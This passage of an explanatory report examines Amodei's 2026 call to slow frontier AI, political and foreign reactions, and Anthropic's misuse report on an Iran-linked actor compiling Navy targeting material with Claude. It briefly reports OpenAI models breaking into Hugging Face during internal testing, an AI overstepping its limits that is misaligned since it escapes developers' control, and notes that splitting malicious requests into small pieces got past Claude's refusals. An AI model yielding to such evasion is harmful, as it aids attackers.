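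Some of this was already compulsory in Europe. Constantin pointed out that since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Amodei's essay did not mention Europe. The European rules overlap with his plan on testing and reporting, but the duties Constantin listed do not include a permanent outside team in the company's offices or a limit on the speed of progress.

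### Could the companies slow down on their own?

In the next part of the plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay better products is the kind it is meant to prevent. He therefore asked Washington to mediate the companies' safety discussions or to grant a narrow waiver permitting them. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the European Union could not grant an equivalent waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

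Sacks replied that the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver. He wrote that they were the ones at the frontier of AI development, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said they should stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

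Part of this is hard to answer, because nothing in antitrust law prevents Anthropic from deciding by itself to train its next model more slowly. On 12 September it promised outside scrutiny but did not commit to a particular pace. The proposers reply that a company that slows alone gives up its place to whoever worries least, as the experts told Nolan in July and as Coxon and Benton described from inside. That reply is weaker for a company with a comfortable lead, which could lose some of it, than for one that is barely ahead. Liability is also limited, because it compensates people only after the harm and only as far as the company can pay. Such compensation would help little if the harm is as large as Amodei fears.

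Sacks's alternative also depends on the companies agreeing, so it carries the same legal risk. Eight days after the essay, Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the main US antitrust statute. They used the companies' public statements to allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI. The lawsuit shows that the legal risk Amodei raised was real, though filing a complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law.

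### China and the limits of verification

In the remaining part of the plan, Amodei wanted the US and other democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The plan's outline does not name China, the obvious case. According to Nolan, Amodei suggested starting with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy could give developers the time they needed "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

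In these passages he only partly answered the argument he had made in January. He still offered no way to compel an authoritarian state to slow down. He now proposed that democracies start slowing down anyway, but only by as much as their lead allowed. The plan therefore works only if the lead is longer than the delay. President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, citing the competition with China.

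Some researchers think that a year or two would be too short in any case. Amodei published a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), at the end of November. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement was probably unavoidable. He wanted the US to pause its AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate hard. In the November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His view of halting AI development had hardly changed since January, although his view of slowing it had.

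Whether anyone could verify an agreement with China depends on what it restricts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the US and China would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research. They treat verification as essential because the parties do not trust each other. Limits on scale look easier to check, since large training runs need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both. Research is easier to hide because a better training method may amount to a few pages of code, and if models are doing the research, there may be no large staff to observe.

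The claim that nobody could verify a global slowdown was largely accurate in September 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" had already acknowledged that the necessary tools did not exist, and treated this as a reason to start building them. IFP came to a similar conclusion and recommended that Washington use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. The lack of tools is therefore a reason not to sign a strict agreement immediately, but it has little bearing on whether to begin preparing for one.

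### What Altman and Musk endorsed

On 12 September, Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He praised the idea of giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, committed OpenAI to it and said that details would follow. Constantin reported no conditions on this commitment, which covered the evaluators but not how much OpenAI would slow down. Altman also said that people at OpenAI had lately been talking a lot about the pace of development, and that the company would not wait for an antitrust waiver. The consumers later quoted the remark about the waiver in their lawsuit.

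Musk's endorsement read, in full, "Dario is right." He set no conditions and did not say which part of a long essay he meant. Readers can take the post as support for slowing down in general, but it did not commit xAI to admitting evaluators or to anything else.

The three executives therefore agreed on much less than the phrase "calls for a slowdown" suggests. All three accepted that AI was moving too fast, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access, but none announced a slower schedule that day. By 16 September, the Associated Press was reporting that the agreement would be harder to put into practice than to reach (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026). Neither Altman's post nor Musk's gave cyberattacks or military networks as a reason.

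### The objection of self-interest

Many critics first questioned the motives of those calling for a slowdown. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Those accusations came in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, reported that the French company Mistral and other European developers accused their US rivals of using safety to entrench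 their lead.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a shared limit on the pace of development usually favors whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself described preserving commercial advantage as a benefit of coordination. In the essay he acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He replied that the company had tried to put prudence before profit and had always spent a substantial share of its effort on safety. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, although evaluators who are free to publish could eventually help.

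Commercial advantage does not explain some of the support well, however. Altman and Musk endorsed a rival's plan, and if Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead, a speed limit would make it harder for them to catch up. They may have calculated that slowing the leader would help them, or that an endorsement without a schedule would commit them to nothing. The July letter drew signatures from several competing companies. Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

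Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern might be sincere, but he argued that a chief executive's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, so the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself. This is a reason not to let Amodei set the pace of AI development, but it does not refute the claim that the pace is too fast. It also supports the parts of Amodei's plan that depend on government, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not carry out alone.

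## Trump's and Vance's rejection of a slowdown

On Thursday 10 September, the day of Stanton's speech and two days before Amodei's essay, President Trump dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. He was leaving Dallas at the time, according to Stanciuc. The following Sunday and Monday, he rejected a slowdown in remarks to reporters, on social media and in a phone call to a conference. Vice President JD Vance took a milder position that Monday and explained it at more length later in the month.

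### Trump's statements on 13 and 14 September

On Sunday 13 September, while Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

He did not reject all rules, saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang, who covered the remarks for the Associated Press, noted that he did not identify those forces or say what the guardrails might be. They also reported that he said winning would help address the risks.

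By Monday morning Trump had narrowed the guardrails to one, writing on Truth Social that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the country already had one. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, reproduced most of the post. In it Trump said his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and he named Amodei, "who is now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

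In the same post, Trump described "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it. The mention of data centers suggests that Amodei was not his only target. Data centers had become an election issue, and residents of many towns were trying to keep them out because of the farmland, water and electricity they use. Trump treated these residents and researchers who fear losing control of a model as part of one campaign, though the two groups want quite different things.

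Later on Monday, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was on stage in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump said in the five-minute call. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Some outlets applied the word "hoax" more widely, as Global News did in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). His second sentence fits a narrower reading, in which the hoax is the idea of machines seizing power, and he did not tell Huang that AI-assisted hacking was a hoax.

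The words "full speed" do not appear in any of the remarks that the Associated Press, Axios, TheWrap and The Straits Times quoted. The idea that Trump used them may come from paraphrases. *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*, a summary of the Post story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported that Trump and Vance wanted AI work to continue "hız kesmeden", which means "without slowing down". That phrase fairly describes Trump's position, but it is the agency's wording. The Turkish verb also places the two men's comments before the events in the story, which a quick translation can easily lose.

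### Vance's statements

Vance told reporters on 14 September that AI was "something that we're concerned by" and that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", according to *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS. He cited the race with China as a reason to be careful. Asked whether Congress or the White House should lead, he said he would like them to agree on any rules so that the rules would last. He neither endorsed nor explicitly rejected a pause.

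Vance was more suspicious of the companies. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quoted him as feeling "a little bit weird" that so many developers were begging the government to regulate them. He said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but didn't explain what he thought it concealed. He also said he didn't think Americans should be "scared of anything".

Vance gave a fuller version of his argument on the *All-In* podcast, which Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) covered on 16 September. He objected to developers who said they had built Frankenstein and then proposed a world government for AI as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. If it was too late to stop, he argued, they should build defenses and give them to the companies that needed them.

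Vance returned to the subject after a White House meeting with technology executives at the end of September. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he complained of "doomerism" and said that AI would not take over the country's nuclear weapons, as the fictional Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. He thought careless developers could build products that hurt people, but he preferred to rely on competition and existing product liability law as safeguards and wanted the government to add rules only if those failed.

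On 14 September, Trump said that AI needed no control except a capable president, while Vance discussed how Congress and the White House might agree on regulation. By the end of the month, Vance had moved closer to Trump's position by putting new rules last, though he still said that careful regulation could make people safer.

### The argument from competition with China

Trump never set out his case at length, but he claimed in his remarks that whoever leads in AI gains a decisive advantage, that the United States leads now, and that slowing down would hand the lead to China. He also claimed that the government already has enough legal power over AI companies and that the people calling for restraint are not sincere.

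The claims about China are arguments against a slowdown, while those about legal power and sincerity are mainly arguments against new rules. The reporter's question at Doonbeg and Trump's answers combined the two subjects, but a country can have one without the other. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would take some of a developer's staff time but barely delay its next model, so competition with China is a weak reason to refuse that kind of rule.

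In television interviews on 13 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI did not run away, but also said that losing the American edge to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act so that the pace of AI development could slow. Superville and Tang noted that neither offered concrete steps.

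### What the leader would win

Amodei accepts much of the claim that leadership matters, but he and Trump disagree about what follows from it. In his essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). In his CBS News interview, he said that everyone had an incentive to get ahead because the military advantage was so large.

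Trump did not say what winning would mean. It could mean gaining a lead that nobody can close. That might happen if AI systems began to design better successors by themselves, because the first country with such systems could pull away from the others even if it had started only slightly ahead. In that case, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal.

But a developer in that position would also have to keep control of what it had built. Sunil quoted a statement by Altman warning that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use an extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. An American victory would prevent China from being the one to impose its views. It would not keep the winning model under its owners' control or stop an American company or official from misusing it. Winning would therefore address only some of the risks,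 though Trump suggested it would take care of them.

Winning could also mean staying ahead in a contest that never ends, as countries try to do with aircraft or chips. The leader would have better tools for a while, and the follower would get similar ones later. Such a lead is useful, especially in a war, but a month's delay would shorten it by only about a month. "Whoever wins AI wins" would then be an exaggeration, and the country could reasonably give up some of its lead to work on safety.

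Trump's slogan is thus most convincing if AI becomes powerful enough to escape human control, the possibility he laughed off with Huang. His position depends on AI being strong enough to settle a contest between great powers without threatening the country that owns it. This is conceivable, but he gave no reason to expect it.

### The American lead and the price of a delay

The United States does lead. As of December 2026, American companies make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. However, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), cited a CNBC report that Chinese start-ups had been gaining on OpenAI and Anthropic in recent months, which had alarmed members of Congress and people in Silicon Valley.

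Any such estimate is rough. It compares public models, and developers in both countries may have better ones they haven't released. The gap in general ability may also differ from the gap in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. And a military gains nothing from a model until it uses it, which can take longer than the gap itself.

Whether a slowdown would give away the lead depends on how long it lasts and what China does meanwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese developers are eight months behind and that American developers take a year longer than planned to reach some new level of ability. If the Chinese keep to their schedule, they reach that level four months before the Americans. If chip restrictions delay them by six months, they reach it two months after the Americans.

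Trump's objection is strong here because Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" and the lead in public models seems to be shorter than that. According to 观察者网, Amodei himself warned in his essay that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States heavily restricted its own AI, expecting China to do the same, and China did not. He therefore wanted strict verification of any agreement.

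His plan would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. With a lead of eight months, they could not slow down for a year or two without slowing China as well.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centers abroad. 观察者网 added that he wanted tighter protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and restrictions on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Anyone who accepts Trump's first three claims has a reason to support these measures, whatever they think about the pace of American development.

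An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they learn from American models through distillation, because those models would improve more slowly. Nobody has shown how large this effect is. It would be small for a company that had nearly caught up and was doing its own research.

Trump's allies weakened the China argument in another way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies on 13 September that if they found their unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, he supported their decision. Garekar reported that he asked them only to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". According to 观察者网, he also said that giving up some performance for reliability was good business. Vance advised anyone building Frankenstein to stop.

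If a delay would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies chose it or the government arranged it. Trump's argument about competition would therefore also count against the advice from Sacks and Vance, unless they expected the companies to do nothing. They were evidently less worried about a delay than about who would write the rules.

### Reactions in China and Europe

The official Chinese response does not fit Trump's claim that China was happy about the campaign against AI. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, presented this as criticism of the calls to slow down. The Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*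 (2026) described it more narrowly, as an objection to Amodei's wish to curb China's abilities.

The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, took up the second theme. It carried an official comment that the essay was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan attributed the comment to the commerce ministry, although other reports of that day's reaction named the foreign ministry. The newspaper also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips and computing power. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of a Shenzhen research institute, argued that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security turns itself into "strategic infrastructure".

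These reactions are poor evidence of what Beijing would do if the United States slowed down. Beijing could resent the chip restrictions and still welcome an American slowdown, and it would have no reason to say so. But Xiang identified a problem with the plan, which is that the measures that would make a slowdown safe for the United States are the ones most likely to deter China from joining it.

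Coxon and Amodei also differed on the terms for China. Coxon hoped for "mutual slowing", in which people in both countries reached the same conclusion about the danger, while Amodei's near-term plan would keep the United States ahead. A Chinese official could consistently reject Amodei's plan and accept mutual slowing, though none of the Chinese officials and researchers in these reports endorsed either.

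European governments gave the proposal little support. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, they said that halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not proposed a halt, so their answer does not show what they thought of a slower pace with outside testing. Hsiao concluded that Washington, Beijing and Europe had little common ground for the coordinated slowdown that supporters wanted.

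### Existing powers and the June 2026 executive order

In June 2026 the government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking, Garekar reported. Scribner wrote that the Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger the military, and had stalled the release of its Mythos model. Trump probably had such episodes in mind when he claimed to have stopped Amodei from doing bad "things", although he gave no examples. The White House did not immediately answer Scribner's request for comment.

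These powers have limits. Officials used export-control law for the June ban because, as Garekar pointed out, the United States has no safety law written for AI. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They give the government some control over a model's release, but they were not designed to govern how a developer trains or tests a model internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, before any release. Criminal law applies there, but prosecutors normally act after the harm and often have to prove intent, which is difficult when nobody told the software to break in.

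Trump's executive order of June 2026 let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models, according to Garekar. Amodei asked that same month for compulsory testing by outsiders. The order continued the policy Trump had begun in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's directive on AI oversight. Six months later, his administration published an action plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny.

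The result was a voluntary review alongside a power to ban models at short notice. The government can act fast when officials notice a danger, but they may miss one because the developer with the most worrying model can decline the review. Companies also have little information about what would get a model banned.

Relying on a president as the only guardrail has the same weakness. Even a very able president must learn about a dangerous model in time, and can provide protection only while in office. Amodei's botnet forecast was for 2027, within Trump's term, but the problem of controlling advanced AI will presumably continue after that term ends in January 2029. Trump's reference to existing regulatory power suggests that even he did not mean the slogan literally.

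Vance's preferred safeguards, competition and product liability, avoid that dependence on one person. Competition rewards companies whose products work, since customers can drop an unreliable model, but Coxon and other researchers also blamed it for the haste. Liability would be hard to apply to attacks on military networks. If a foreign intelligence service used an American model to break into the Pentagon's networks, a court would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer. If the service used a Chinese model, an American court would probably have little power over the developer.

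### The charge of insincerity

Trump said Amodei was pretending, and Vance suspected a Trojan horse. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules to protect an early leader from newer rivals. He also said the companies were worried about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

In another post, quoted by Garekar, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the executives were seeking a commercial advantage, since they would gain none from rules that ruined their companies. The two accusations are consistent only if the executives expected weak rules, which Trump did not say.

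The companies' conduct gives the skeptics some support. An executive could have shown that the new caution was real by naming a forthcoming model it would delay, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion article of 16 September, noted that nobody involved had done so.

On the podcast, however, Vance disputed the charge against Amodei, only days after calling the companies' appeals a Trojan horse. He said he did not know Amodei well, but that everyone he knew described him as "very earnest" and his view as "a deeply held belief". "It's not cynical," Vance said, adding that it was not about regulatory capture.

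The executives also persisted. By mid-September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had joined those who broadly agreed with Amodei. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. A company can easily repeat a request for months, so this is only modest evidence of sincerity, but it does make the September statements look less like a passing publicity effort.

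Even proof that the warnings were insincere would not refute them. To show that they described "things that won't happen", Trump needed an argument about what AI models can do, and he gave none in his remarks at Doonbeg.

### Cyberattacks and Stanton's warning

Neither Trump nor Vance mentioned Stanton, his speech or the Pentagon's networks in the remarks these outlets reported, and none of the reports quoted a White House statement about the warning. Trump spoke at Doonbeg three days after Stanton's speech, but he was answering a question about the industry and Amodei's call. All of Trump's statements of 13 and 14 September came before the Post's story.

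Vance came closest to Stanton's subject at the end of September, nearly two weeks after that story. He called cyber capability "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far and said they were remarkably good at helping hackers break into systems. He was talking mainly about private companies. "The best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense," he said, and he thought companies exposed to such attacks were well placed to build tools that patch software.

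On the podcast, Vance had complained that companies desperate for protection against Anthropic's newest models could not get the defensive tools. Wider access would help defenders, but attackers can usually use the same tools to find flaws, and officials had banned two of Anthropic's models in June because of that risk. Vance did not say how a developer should distinguish defenders from attackers.

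His approach is compatible with Stanton's, since both men wanted better defenses and neither asked for slower development. It would only partly help the Pentagon, however. Better AI tools could find more flaws and write more patches, but Stanton's complaint was that the department had spent decades putting off installing them.

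## The CBS News report of 16 September on AI and the targeting of US forces

CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* appeared on 16 September 2026, a day before the Post's story about Stanton's warning. Its author, Lauren Fichten, attributed the headline's claim to experts. The article was about an Iran-linked user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, who had tried to target US naval forces during the US war with Iran.

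Targeting means finding, identifying and tracking forces so that somebody can attack them, and it need not involve breaking into anything. A person with binoculars and a telephone can report which ships leave a harbor, even if the crews have patched their computers well. Stanton was talking about intruders inside the Pentagon's networks, so the CBS article dealt with a different danger. Its case came from a report on the misuse of Claude that Anthropic had published on 10 September, the day Stanton spoke, so the article was not a reply to him.

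### The naval case in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to missile design. Ynet's *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* (2026) put the Anthropic report's length at 154 pages. The naval case takes up two short paragraphs among the surveillance cases. A separate part on conventional weapons follows, with six cases from China, Russia and Yemen.

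According to Anthropic, an "Iran-nexus threat actor" used Claude to gather and analyze public information and turn it into recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built a program to process the information and compiled the results into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". The material included the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and the names of US personnel, taken from captions of public military photographs. It also included scripts for requesting commercial satellite images and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The user also had Claude list known vulnerabilities in equipment found on ships.

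"Iran-nexus" is a looser description than some headlines suggested. Ceder (2026), in *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, named the country itself as the user, as did Ynet. That reading has some support, because the same account was also writing software for Iranian state systems, including a domestic surveillance platform that combined license-plate readers with equipment for intercepting mobile phone identifiers. The user may therefore have been a state employee or contractor, but Anthropic did not say that anyone in the Iranian government had ordered the naval work. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, pointed out that the company also did not identify the user, ships, bases or operating areas. These news stories all rely on Anthropic's account.

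Anthropic wrote that the misuse in its report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one case, which concerned distillation and was unrelated to the Navy. The company did not specify which model the Iran-linked user chose. Ynet's phrase "an advanced version" of Claude is therefore only loosely accurate, and an adversary evidently did not need the best available model to produce the handbooks.

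Anthropic banned the account, built new ways to detect similar behavior and shared what it knew with government authorities. A ban can only stop someone from using Claude again. It does not erase finished handbooks, and the user may still have a working copy of the program, although Ynet reported that the company had thwarted the operation. Anthropic acknowledged such limits in other cases. A surveillance system that a consultant had built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service kept running on local computers after the ban. The operator of a service that gave biologists in blocked countries covert access to Claude was back within days.

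It is also uncertain whether the handbooks contributed to any attack. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, it was unclear whether any specific Iranian military operation had used intelligence produced with Claude. Anthropic's description of the case mentions no such operation. Iran's recent attacks on US destroyers and naval facilities in the Gulf are weak evidence of a connection, since Iran has its own radars, drones and patrol boats for finding targets. Anthropic also gave no dates for the naval case. Its report covers a period that began more than two months before the US-Israeli strike of 28 February that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the user may have started before the war.

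### What was public already and what Claude added

Everything Anthropic said the handbooks contained came from public sources. The Navy or its photographers had published the pictures with the names underneath. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a transponder's signal, and companies sell satellite images to the public. The list of websites is the clearest example, because other people must already have been posting ship movements online. Schuler wrote that much of the information was open and that Claude had helped to automate its collection, analysis and packaging.

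That packaging can still do harm. Intelligence officers have long worried about what they call the mosaic effect, in which separately harmless facts reveal something sensitive when combined. A caption naming a sailor and a photograph of a ship leaving port each reveal little, but together they may show who is at sea and when they left. Stanton's point about chaining minor software flaws follows the same logic, and in both cases the effort needed to combine the pieces used to provide protection.

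Anthropic calls the additional harm that AI makes possible "uplift", and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. It published no such measurements for the naval case, so readers can't tell from the report how much of that work AI removed. It did not say how long the handbooks took, how many ships they covered or how accurate they were. It gave more exact details elsewhere in the report, for instance about a criminal who went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

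Speed is the most plausible gain. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each of 60 public sources, one pass takes ten hours, and the first answers are nearly ten hours old by the end. A program can repeat the search many times a day, and Claude can help somebody write that program much faster. The speed hardly matters for a naval base, which will be in the same place next week, but it may determine whether information about a ship is worth having.

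Claude probably also increased the scale of the work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Axios added that a single official or contractor could increasingly automate work that had once required a team. That fits the naval case, in which one account handled both the handbooks and the software for the Iranian state. Klein's comment also suggests a modest reading of "easier than ever", since Iran had good reason to watch the US Navy before Claude existed and presumably did.

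The evidence on skill is mixed. On the same day as the threat report, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which describes tests by its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. The tests included working out where people are from fragments of information and designing drones to strike a moving target. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models could do what only scarce, highly trained experts could do before. This is good evidence that AI can supply missing expertise, but the tasks were simulations, and they do not show that the Iran-linked user lacked that expertise. Somebody who builds surveillance platforms for a government can probably write a program to collect web pages without help, though more slowly.

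Anthropic found much the same in its cases of weapons development. The users already had the hardware and knew how it worked, and they turned to Claude for the software. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concluded more broadly that AI lets very small groups do work that used to take large teams of specialists. The Malian consultant's case supports this, since he used Claude as his main engineering workforce for a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The naval case supports it only for collecting and writing up information, which is a small part of a military operation.

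The work is also easier when the model refuses less often. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, presented the misuse of commercial American AI, despite its safeguards, as a sign of what was to come. Anthropic did not say whether Claude had refused any of the naval requests. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. Many steps in compiling a naval handbook would look innocent on their own, since ship-spotters, journalists and insurers also look up where vessels are.

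Anthropic's report does not show how common this kind of targeting is. The company chose its most notable cases and said they were not typical misuse, so they are not evidence that thousands of similar handbooks exist. However, Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. One user in China used Claude alongside another model that ran on an internal network, where no American company could monitor it. The report may therefore make such misuse look more frequent among Claude's users than it is, while leaving out what adversaries do with other models.

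Anthropic also has its own interests here. A report that shows it catching spies is good publicity, and two days later its chief executive called for a slowdown. But the company was also admitting that its product had helped an adversary compile material on US forces in wartime, and it is less likely to have invented something so embarrassing.

With these reservations, "easier than ever" is probably true of finding and organizing public information about US forces, because satellite pictures and online ship trackers had been making this easier for years before AI models came into use. But targeting also includes knowing where a ship is when the weapon arrives, and the naval case contains little evidence about that.

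### Why a moving ship is hard to target

A satellite photograph shows where a ship was when the satellite passed. At 30 knots, a speed many warships can reach, a ship travels about 56 kilometers in an hour. If an attacker knows its position at noon but not its course, then at one o'clock it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 10,000 square kilometers. By six o'clock the radius is six times as large, and the circle covers about 350,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Germany. A month-old handbook gives no useful position, although it may help an analyst recognize the ship or guess where it usually goes.

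A transponder continually broadcasts a ship's position, but a warship's crew can switch it off. The attacker then needs another way to watch the ship, such as radar, a drone or a boat, and has to keep it in view or find it again shortly before firing. The people who control the weapon need the latest position quickly. The ship keeps moving during the weapon's flight, so the weapon must either receive corrections or find the ship with its own sensor. Finally, it has to get past the ship's defenses. Reading captions on old photographs would not help with these steps, though an AI model can help with several of them in other ways.

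The Gulf's geography makes an attacker's task easier. The Strait of Hormuz is less than 40 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so an attacker looking for a ship there has much less water to search than in the open ocean. Observers on the coast can see much of the traffic. Old information about a ship's habits is also more useful when the ship has few routes to choose from.

The attacks that IANS described fit this difference between fixed and moving targets. Iran attacked Naval Support Activity Bahrain, the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. By the American account, the warships evaded the attacks, but the facility on land was damaged. The US government had an interest in playing down its losses, and one set of attacks cannot establish a rule. Still, the headquarters has been in a well-known location for decades, so finding it did not require an AI model.

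Some of Anthropic's other cases come closer to the later steps of an attack. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a rocket meant to home in on its target in the last phase of flight. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

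A user in China developed about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defenses. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability and worked out which to suppress first. It modeled systems comparable to the American missile defense systems Patriot and THAAD. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar site and major air bases. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

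This is a stronger example of AI-assisted targeting than the Iranian handbooks because the software helped plan an attack rather than just describe the forces. But most of the places Anthropic named were fixed sites. The company also cautioned that its counts of the systems the user mentioned reflected the user's interests, not what the software could do.

### Where targeting meets network attacks

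Protecting forces from targeting and defending a network take different work, done by different people. Patching a server does not remove a destroyer from a satellite picture or a sailor's name from a caption. Stanton can order the organizations that run the Pentagon's networks to fix a flaw, but he has no comparable authority over a satellite company or a hobbyist who photographs ships from the beach. The Navy can limit what it publishes and when its ships transmit, but it cannot withdraw what other people have already put online.

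The dangers overlap in the last part of the naval case, the research into shipboard systems. The user had Claude catalog known vulnerabilities in satellite communication terminals for ships, Cisco communications equipment and industrial control products, which run machinery. An intruder who exploited them might be able to interrupt a ship's communications or learn its recent position, which public sources lack.

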